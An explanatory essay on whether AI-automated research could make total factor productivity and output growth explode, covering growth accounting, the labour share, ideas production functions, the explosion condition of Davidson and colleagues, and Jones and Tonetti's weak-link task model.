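# Automated research, productivity growth and wages: could AI cause an explosion in total factor productivity?

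## Productivity, wages and the labour share: what the question means

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount an economy produces from each unit of labour and capital combined. When it rises, the same workers with the same machines produce more, often because somebody has found a better way of doing things. It is one of the main sources of rising living standards, and it grows slowly. In American business it has risen by about 0.9% a year since 1987. At that rate it doubles in roughly 77 years.

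Part of that improvement comes from research, which until now people have done. If AI systems took over scientific and engineering work, new ideas could arrive much faster and TFP growth could speed up sharply, or even "explode". Economists disagree about whether this would happen and how it would affect wages, which might be higher or lower than today's in a richer economy that needs fewer workers.

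### How economists measure TFP

Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians obtain it by subtraction, a method known as growth accounting. They start from the growth of output, take away the part that extra labour and extra capital explain, and treat what is left as productivity growth. Each input counts in proportion to its share of total costs:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

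In 2025, for example, output in U.S. private business outside farming grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital here includes software and past research as well as buildings and equipment, and labour includes both hours worked and shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce. The Bureau's figures imply a weight of about three-eighths on capital and five-eighths on labour, so capital contributed about 1.0 percentage point of output growth (3/8 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (5/8 × 1.1). Subtracting both from 2.6 leaves total factor productivity growth of about 0.9%. The Bureau's own figure, which avoids this rounding, is 0.8%.

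Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, usually grows faster than TFP. It rose 2.2% in 2025, and TFP growth accounted for well under half of that. Most of the rest came from workers having more capital to work with. A firm that buys each employee a better machine raises its output per hour even if nobody has invented anything.

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes not only technology but also better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms, and errors in measuring output. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, regards it as the best available proxy for technological progress but points out that the output of a hospital or a law firm is hard to measure and that a free chatbot adds little to measured GDP. A burst of invention could therefore raise measured TFP only slightly for some time.

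In another respect, growth accounting understates the importance of TFP. Higher productivity raises output, and people invest some of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again. If capital grows as fast as output and has a weight of three-eighths, each additional percentage point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.6 percentage points to the growth of output per worker.

### Average pay and the labour share

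The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay. Total pay is therefore the labour share times total output, and dividing both sides by the number of workers gives

average pay = output per worker × labour share

This is true by definition, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages. Suppose output per worker is $150,000 and the labour share is 60%, so that average pay is $90,000. Machines then take over much of the work, output per worker doubles to $300,000 and the labour share drops to 40%. Average pay rises by a third to $120,000, even though workers as a group receive a much smaller share of output. If the share had dropped to 30%, average pay would have stayed at $90,000, and at 20% it would have fallen to $60,000.

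The United States has lately seen a mild version of the first outcome. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, with the labour share at its lowest since the series began in 1947. (The percentages do not fit the identity exactly, partly because the Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, which can move differently from the prices of what businesses produce.)

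Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, frame the question about wages in terms of output multiplied by the labour share. Full automation would make output explode and the labour share plummet, so total wages could rise or fall. Even if the average wage rose, workers with skills that machines cannot supply might gain a great deal while others lose.

### The ideas production function

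To connect research with TFP, economists use an ideas production function, an equation that relates the speed of technological progress to the research effort going in and the level of technology already reached. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this form:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort (in the simplest case, the number of researchers), and a constant that sets the units is left out.

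The exponent λ (lambda) reflects the parallelisation penalty, the loss from many people working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster, because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. If β is 3, it cuts that rate to an eighth of what it was.

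The long-run effect of research effort on technology depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. When research effort rises by 1%, the level of technology eventually rises by r%. This follows from holding the growth rate in the equation fixed and solving for A, which gives A proportional to R^(λ/β).

If λ is 1 and β is 3, then r is 1/3, which is close to a widely used estimate for the American economy as a whole. When an economy that has been growing steadily doubles its research effort, technology at first improves twice as fast. But each advance makes the next one harder. Once technology is 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed, the added difficulty cancels the added effort, because 1.26 cubed is about 2. Growth then returns to its old rate, with technology still 26% above its old path.

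The same arithmetic shows why research by people gives steady growth only while the number of researchers keeps rising. If the number of researchers in this example stopped growing when technology was improving by 1% a year, the rate would fall to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. Keeping it at 1% would require research effort to grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In general, the long-run growth rate of technology is r times the growth rate of research effort.

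Economists call models of this type "semi-endogenous". Growth comes from research, which the model explains, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. In the rival "fully endogenous" models, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. The simplest of those models sets β to zero. Jones argues that it is hard to reconcile with US data, because the effective number of researchers has grown many times over since the 1930s while TFP growth has stayed level or declined.

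Population growth, however, accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950, according to Jones. More than 80% came from rising education, a better match of people to jobs and a growing proportion of people in research, and none of these trends can continue for ever. On this account, growth would slow in the coming decades unless something else increased the supply of research.

### When machines do the research

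According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, growth accelerated over the centuries because higher output supported a larger population, which had more ideas, which raised output further. The demographic transition, in which families came to have fewer children as incomes rose, broke that loop in the late nineteenth century.

Machine researchers could restore it, because money buys them. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more chips and power stations, and these run more research. Trammell and Korinek represent the change by putting the capital stock where the number of researchers used to be. Capital grows along with output, and output grows along with technology, so research effort now rises with A itself. For a constant population the equation becomes

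growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words whether r is above 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add machines to look for them, and growth still fades unless the population grows. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate with no extra people at all. Above 1, every advance makes the next one come sooner.

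At r = 1/3, automating research raises the long-run growth rate only slightly. With a population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Growth could still be fast for a time while the economy moves capital into research. The threshold of 1 applies to an economy that still needs people to make ordinary goods. If machines can do that work too, extra output leads to extra capital much more freely, which strengthens the feedback loop and lets growth take off at a lower r.

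### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Economists use "balanced growth" for a state in which output, technology and the other main quantities each grow exponentially, that is, at a constant percentage rate. Growth is explosive when the rate itself keeps rising. In the most extreme form, hyperbolic growth, output in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table compares two economies that both start with a size of 100 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The rate stays at 2% in the exponential economy and rises in proportion to the economy's size in the hyperbolic one.

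| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 182 | 250 | 5% |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 246 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 272 | infinite | infinite |

For the first two decades the economies look much alike. The hyperbolic one doubles in 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so its size grows without limit as year 50 approaches. Its growth rate passes 30% a year, which Open Philanthropy calls wholly unprecedented, only in year 47.

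No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by a date like year 50, because some shortage it leaves out will have begun to matter. Growth can also be explosive without such a date, for instance if the growth rate itself rises by a steady percentage each year.

### Complements and substitutes

Shortages of work that machines cannot do are the most likely to matter, and how much they matter depends on how easily one input can replace another. A removal firm, for example, has to drive vans and carry furniture. Even if driving became free and instantaneous, the firm could empty only as many houses as its porters could clear, so driving and carrying are complements. A self-driving van and a human driver are substitutes because either can get the furniture to the new address.

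The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs they use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Economists call the inputs gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

The difference is large when one input becomes abundant. Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, and machines make one of them a hundred times more plentiful while the other stays the same. In the standard formula, output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.98, and even an unlimited supply of the first task would only double it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that production cannot do without "weak links", because the scarcest one limits output. Research may have weak links as well. Jones (2026),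 in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine but laborious calculation that computers do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also determines how the labour share changes as machines multiply. If the elasticity is below 1, the two are gross complements, and labour's share of income rises because labour is now the scarce input. If it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and labour's share falls. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity in today's economy at no more than 1. Much of the debate about AI is over whether it will raise the elasticity above 1.

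### The regularities at stake

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that in industrial economies, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over the long run and the labour share stayed roughly constant. American output per person, for example, has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. Growth theory has largely developed around these two regularities. Where both hold, the identity for average pay means that wages rise in step with output per worker, which is why people came to expect productivity growth to raise wages more or less automatically.

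Neither regularity has to continue, and AI could end both. Trammell and Korinek point out that world growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, so a constant growth rate is fairly new.

Economists have taken three main positions on growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automated research can make growth explode if the rising difficulty of finding ideas is outweighed by the combined effect of advances that feed into further research and output that funds more of it. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do will hold back total output even after machines have taken over most of the others. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that growth could become perhaps ten times faster than today, mainly because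 AI takes over ordinary work across the economy, with formal research playing a minor part.

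## The case that automated research would make growth explode

The idea of an explosion began with the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once people had designed a good enough machine, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". He thought that an "explosion" would "clearly" follow and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In the mid-1960s he called this an intelligence explosion, a name still used today.

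It is less clear than Good thought. A better machine designs its successor faster, but the successor may also be harder to design. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put his idea into one equation, in which a machine's ability, A, determines how fast that ability grows:

growth rate of A = A^ω

The exponent ω corresponds to λ − β in the ideas production function, so ability explodes if ω is above zero and its growth slows if ω is below zero.

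Suppose a machine needs a year to double its ability, and that with twice the ability it works twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If each doubling takes three times as much work instead, the machine keeps improving itself forever but there is no explosion, because the second doubling takes 18 months, the third 27 months and the tenth 38 years.

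*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to AI software, assuming that AI does all the research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, so progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. If this pattern continued forever, software quality would become infinite before month 19.

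Such dates call for caution. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their article. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats acceleration as part of an S-shaped curve that flattens as technology approaches physical limits. An economy could still change enormously before reaching those limits.

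### Two feedback loops

Good's machine needs only its own intelligence, but real AI systems also need chips, which cost money. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed to train a model to a given standard by about two-thirds a year since 2012. An economic model of AI progress has to explain both trends.

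The working paper by Davidson and colleagues divides the economy into four sectors. One makes ordinary goods and services. The other three do research, one each on AI software, computer hardware and technology in general. In each sector, AI does some fraction of the work that people used to do. AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems can do, rises when there are more chips, when chips get faster, or when better software gets more out of each chip.

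In the technological feedback loop, AI systems contribute to research that improves AI. They help write better training algorithms, so the same chips can support more or better AI workers. Some of these workers design new chips that run still more AI workers, and these work on both software and hardware. An advance in one field therefore speeds up research in the others, which is why the model is called an innovation network.

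In the economic loop, higher output pays for more machines to do research. In this model the machines also produce goods and services, which raises output directly.

A weaker version of this loop already exists, because people have always invested part of any extra output in new capital. But when the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, so the process fades out. AI changes this because investment can now increase the amount of labour too. In the column, Davidson and colleagues describe the result as increasing returns, with growth exploding if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately yields more than a dollar of output.

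### The explosion condition

Whether the loops are strong enough depends on a single sum. Growth explodes in the model if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the fraction of workers' tasks that AI has taken over in one sector. The sectors are ordinary output (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each r is the returns to research in one field, and 1 − α is the labour share.

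Following the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour once around the loops shows why the terms add up in this way.

- In software research, total effort rises by fS%, and software eventually improves by fS·rS%. Because the same chips now do more work, AI labour rises by that percentage as well.
- Hardware research works in the same way and adds fH·rH%.
- General research improves technology by fA·rA%. Dividing by the labour share adds the effect of the extra investment that follows any rise in productivity.
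- In ordinary production, more AI labour raises output by fY% once other capital has caught up.

The last two items increase output, and higher output pays for proportionally more chips. After one round, the original 1% has produced a further increase in AI labour equal to the sum on the left. If the sum is 0.5, the next round adds 0.5%, the one after adds 0.25%, and the total effect settles at 2%. If the sum is 1.1, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

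Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5 and rA at 0.32, using historical estimates of how much research it has taken to make progress in each field. The labour share is 0.6. The sum then becomes

fY + fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA

and the table shows how much automation it takes to reach the threshold.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight in the sum | Automated share at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
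| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| General research only | 0.53 | out of reach |
| Ordinary production only | 1 | 100% |
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Software research is the part of the process that AI companies are closest to automating. If AI did all of it and nothing else changed, progress would be exactly at the threshold between fading and exploding. Even automating all general research would fall well short of causing an explosion, because new ideas there get harder to find so quickly. But growth would explode if AI took over only 13% of the tasks in every sector.

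That low figure depends mostly on hardware, which supplies two-thirds of the total weight. Computer chips have improved enormously for the research effort that has gone into them, and the model assumes that they will continue to respond as well. If the returns to hardware research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13% to 20%. At 1, the same as for software, it would be 28%. (The column puts the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in producing final goods. By the weights above it is five times, and the factor of ten is closer to the comparison with general research.)

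Automation also has large effects below the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. At 8% the sum is 0.6, so an initial gain of 1% eventually becomes 2.5%. At 12% the sum is 0.9, and the same gain becomes about 10%. An economy that had automated a tenth of its tasks could therefore be growing much faster than today and still be on a balanced path, but only a few percentage points of automation away from an explosion.

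All these figures are based on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. If AI does 13% of a sector's tasks and AI labour becomes a thousand times more plentiful, the sector's total labour input rises about 2.5 times. A million times as much AI labour raises it sixfold. Each additional unit of AI labour adds less, but total labour input has no ceiling, however scarce human labour becomes by comparison. With an elasticity below 1 there would be a ceiling, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

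Forethought reaches a similar view less formally. Its research note puts the chance that software research alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for chip design alone and about 80% for chip production, which requires robots to build the factories. With all three together, the chance rises to around 90%. The note presents these as rough judgements and leaves aside regulation and any other human decision to slow down. The estimates are not independent support for the condition, because Davidson works at Forethought and the note draws on mathematical work by two of the other authors, Halperin and Houlden.

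### Where the condition comes from

The formula extends a 2019 result by Aghion and colleagues. They started from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks and machines can do some of them. Capital replaces labour in each automated task, so the automated share of tasks determines capital's weight in production. Aghion and colleagues applied the same reasoning to research.

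They call hyperbolic growth a "Type II" explosion, and use "Type I" for growth that accelerates without limit but never makes output infinite. Type I happens if machines do all the work in producing goods while technology keeps improving at its usual pace. Output is then proportional to capital, and each advance in technology raises the rate at which capital can reproduce itself. Fully automating research can cause Type II.

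A Type II explosion does not require full automation if the elasticity between tasks is 1. It occurs when

σ/(1 − α) × f/β > 1

Here σ is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%, α is the share of production tasks that machines do, f is the share of research tasks they do, and β is again the difficulty of finding new ideas. The first fraction measures how strongly better technology increases the capital stock, and the second measures how strongly more capital improves technology. Their product measures the strength of the whole loop. In one of the chapter's examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5, so growth explodes if σ is above 0.5.

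The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof of this result. In December 2025 Charles Jones, one of the chapter's three authors, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, printed its answer, a shorter proof of the same condition, and called it elegant. The proof rewrites capital and technology in units that remove the diminishing returns from each equation, which makes it easy to check whether the remaining feedback drives them to infinity in finite time.

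The 2019 condition is a special case of the newer one. If AI does nothing for software or hardware, and output rises in proportion to technology, both reduce to

automated share of research × returns to research > labour share that remains after automation

At today's labour share of 0.6, fully automating research would make growth explode if the returns to research were above 0.6. The threshold was 1 in the earlier, simpler model because people in that model produce goods without capital. With returns of 0.32, an explosion would also require machines to take over nearly half of ordinary production, so that the labour share fell below 0.32.

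If AI took over equal shares of production and general research but did not improve its own software and chips, the threshold for explosive growth would be about 65% of tasks. If AI also improved its software and chips, the threshold would fall to 13%. The case for an early explosion therefore depends heavily on AI's progress in those two fields, and much less on faster progress in medicine, materials or farming.

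### How soon growth would explode

A sum above 1 does not show when growth would explode, so Davidson and colleagues simulate what would happen if AI suddenly took over a certain share of tasks.

| Tasks that AI takes over | Value of the sum | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
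| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |

The scenario with the largest sum is not the fastest, because each round of a loop that runs mainly through software takes little time. Software already improves much more quickly than anything else in the economy. The simulated path starts with software progress of 110% a year. If that rate is continuously compounded, software becomes three times as efficient every year, which matches the two-thirds annual fall in training requirements.

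The timing of the singularity depends heavily on the initial growth rate. In the equation for a single self-improving machine, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by the product of ω and the initial growth rate. With ω at 0.3, that is three years if growth starts at 110% a year and 30 years if it starts at 11%. The recent pace of software progress is the product of a boom in AI investment. If the returns to software research are about 1, progress of 110% a year requires research effort, including the computing power for experiments, to grow by about 110% a year too. If investment in AI slowed before AI could do all the research, the simulation would start from a lower growth rate and the singularity would come later.

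The simulations also use investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. Both are above the US rate of a little over a fifth. Lower investment would delay the explosion because the economy would add machines more slowly, but it would not prevent one, since the condition for an explosion does not depend on the investment rate.

The simulations hold the share of resources that goes to research fixed, but in reality it could rise or fall. Companies might shift people and machines into chip design once they saw how much it returned, which would bring the date forward. But the incentive to do research could also weaken. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each innovation requires some human work and displaces the one before. If AI makes innovations follow each other almost immediately, none of them earns money for long, so companies stop paying for the human work and progress tapers off.

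An alternative calibration in an appendix to the working paper gives a slower acceleration. The six-year scenario is especially sensitive to the returns to software research. Full automation of software contributes 1 to the sum, and the 5% automation elsewhere contributes 0.33, mostly through hardware. If the returns to software research were 0.7, the sum would be barely above 1, and if they were below about 0.67, growth would not explode. Forethought reports a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2 for these returns, so the same scenario could lead to a singularity or a temporary boom. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that output may take many decades to explode when the sum is only slightly above 1.

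These numbers will be hard to measure more precisely. Economists have estimated the returns to research from periods when people did the research and their number grew fairly steadily, but the simulations apply those estimates to an economy that is no longer on a balanced growth path. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers have yet to measure the returns to research away from balanced growth or to estimate an explosion condition that includes the economic feedback loop.

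*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a deeper objection to treating research effort as one quantity that more workers can always increase. On that assumption, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. Running more copies of a system helps only with tasks it can already do. But AI research can also raise the automated share, whereas in the three simulations above AI takes over a given share of tasks at the start.

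Some of the same economists, including Anton Korinek, get much slower growth from a different model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) project the American economy to 2030 under three assumptions about AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Growth of 15% would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it comes with far more automation than the 13% that reaches the threshold in the earlier model. The two results are compatible because the threshold concerns the economy's long-run direction, while the scenarios cover the next four years.

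Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility" and say that the tasks still left to humans, the physical limits on building computers and the pace of automation could delay or prevent an explosion. Other economists mostly disagree with them about that delay. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast contradicts a singularity in six or nine years but does not rule out a slower explosion later in the century, since they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

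## The case that tasks left to people would keep growth slow

Davidson and colleagues' finding that automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity at 0.3, which means that slow progress on any one task can hold back total output.

American history gives some support to this view. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived without lifting long-run growth above its usual 2% a year. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Perhaps these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while longer. Jones thinks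 AI could well speed growth up, but expects the large gains to come late.

### How the model works

Production in the model consists of a fixed list of tasks. Farming, for example, requires tilling the soil and planting seed. People once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat these as different ways of doing the same task, so the list never grows.

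Either labour or capital can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A machine takes over when

machine's output ÷ cost of the machine > worker's output ÷ wage

A better machine, a cheaper machine or a higher wage can each bring about the switch.

Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements. The idea that tasks are complements comes partly from the economist Michael Kremer, who named a theory of economic development after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

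The figure of 0.3 comes from research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many studies puts this elasticity at 0.3, and other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms can also replace labour by handing whole tasks over to machines, which raises these estimates. 0.3 is therefore a reasonable choice, but nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly.

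Automating a task does not raise productivity at first. Suppose a task costs $100 when workers do it, and the cost of using a machine falls by 3.5% a year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $100, so it saves nothing on the day it switches. Ten years later it pays about $70. In this model, automation raises productivity by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

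### What unlimited software would be worth

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI made software free and unlimited, GDP would rise by only about 2%. Firms would save what they now spend on software, but however much of it they had, they would still need their staff, buildings and lorries.

The general formula is

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that goes on the tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The gain equals software's own share when the elasticity is 0.5. It is 0.9% at 0.3 and 6% at 0.75. At 1 it is infinite, because unlimited software could then stand in for everything else.

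Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer, which they assume earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. If AI could do an unlimited amount of this work, GDP would rise by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also gives a gain of 19%, but for half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 19% for that larger share if the elasticity is 0.2.

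Both calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI takes over did no other work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour available for those jobs would double. Even without investment in more machines, GDP would then rise by nearly 50% rather than 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, though this is still far from an explosion.

Computers have become enormously cheaper. The share of business income that goes to the owners of computer equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as an elasticity below 1 implies. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as prices fell. But these data were released in December 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data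 centres. The past share also reflects machines that could do only some kinds of work. A computer that can do a lawyer's or an engineer's job might be a much better substitute for other inputs.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the model to divide past TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

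The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and other sources of growth, such as better products. The second part is the extra growth from using machines where they improve faster than people do. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, which accounts for essentially all TFP growth. The gap was at least 3 points in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined.

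National statistics do not record productivity task by task, so the division requires some inference. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Part of this growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. When a machine takes over a task, its former workers can move to the scarce tasks that remain. At an elasticity of 0.3, output per worker by this measure rises by 1.43% for each 1% fall in the number of tasks left to people. That number fell by about 1.7% a year, which accounts for 2.4 points of growth. Subtracting this from 2.3 leaves the baseline of −0.1.

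For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If the automated tasks used more labour than the average, the baseline was lower and the gap larger, so 3.6 points is a minimum.

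The calculation also requires dates for the automation of each task. Jones and Tonetti got them from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. According to the answers, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. (These are shares of tasks that already existed in 1950. They cannot be compared with Davidson and colleagues' 13%, which is a share of the work that people do today.)

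The finding nearly disappears if automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, because the minimum gap in private business then falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement their own "weak link" and warned that the results could change. The minimum gap across sectors fell from 5 points in January to 3 in March. The method also shows signs of haste, since Jones and Tonetti's printed instructions for the car industry have ChatGPT consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

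Jones and Tonetti then ask how much growth the economy would have lost if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that they accounted for almost none of the economy's costs, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, where a figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. In the January draft, stopping automation eliminated essentially all growth.

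### Simulating the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines quickly but improve people by only about 0.5% a year. The returns to research are one third. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more ideas and even better machines. They call this loop a flywheel.

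The projection has two versions. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950, and growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks can never be automated.

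The numbers have changed with each version of the work. In a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones showed a noticeably faster second scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

| Version (2026) | Past pace continues: income in 2060 compared with steady growth | Computer-like pace: growth in 2030 | Computer-like pace: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
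| January draft | 19% higher | not simulated | not simulated |
| March draft | 13% higher | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May talk | 15% higher | 7.3% | 13.0% |

In the May talk's fast scenario, income in 2050 is 23.5 times its old trend, compared with 7.4 times in the March draft. The slow scenario hardly changed between the two versions.

The dates in the fast scenario are out of date, because it starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year and the American economy has grown far more slowly. It is more useful to count the years from when machines everywhere begin to improve as quickly as computers have. Income then becomes infinite after about 40 years, but growth is above 6% after only ten, which would transform an economy well before that point.

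For the slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first leads to explosive growth and the second to slow growth, but the three paths look the same for about 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) says income would become infinite in about two centuries if automation becomes complete.

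In the third case, a number measures the strength of the flywheel, and growth explodes if it is above 1, as with the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition. The number is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. At 0.95, growth would rise extremely slowly and eventually level off at 19% a year. But 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell whether growth would explode. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, an automation rate of 1.8% a year instead of 1.7% would raise the number above 1, and it was above 1 in the January draft. The prediction of several decades of slow growth is more robust, because it appears in every version that continues the past pace.

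Jones concludes from this work that growth could explode "but slowly!" and gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The dangers could arrive before the benefits, because someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm at once.

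### Explosive growth with weak links

Davidson and colleagues found that weak links do not rule out an explosion if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Each time machines take over a task, people can move to the remaining ones, which raises the limit on output. The outcome depends on whether automation is fast enough to offset the growing scarcity of human work.

Jones and Tonetti's model can quantify this race. If machines could do an unlimited amount of every task they can perform, output would depend only on the tasks left to people. Halving the number of those tasks would put twice as many workers on each one and leave fewer scarce tasks to hold production back. At an elasticity of 0.3, the two effects together multiply maximum output by about 2.7.

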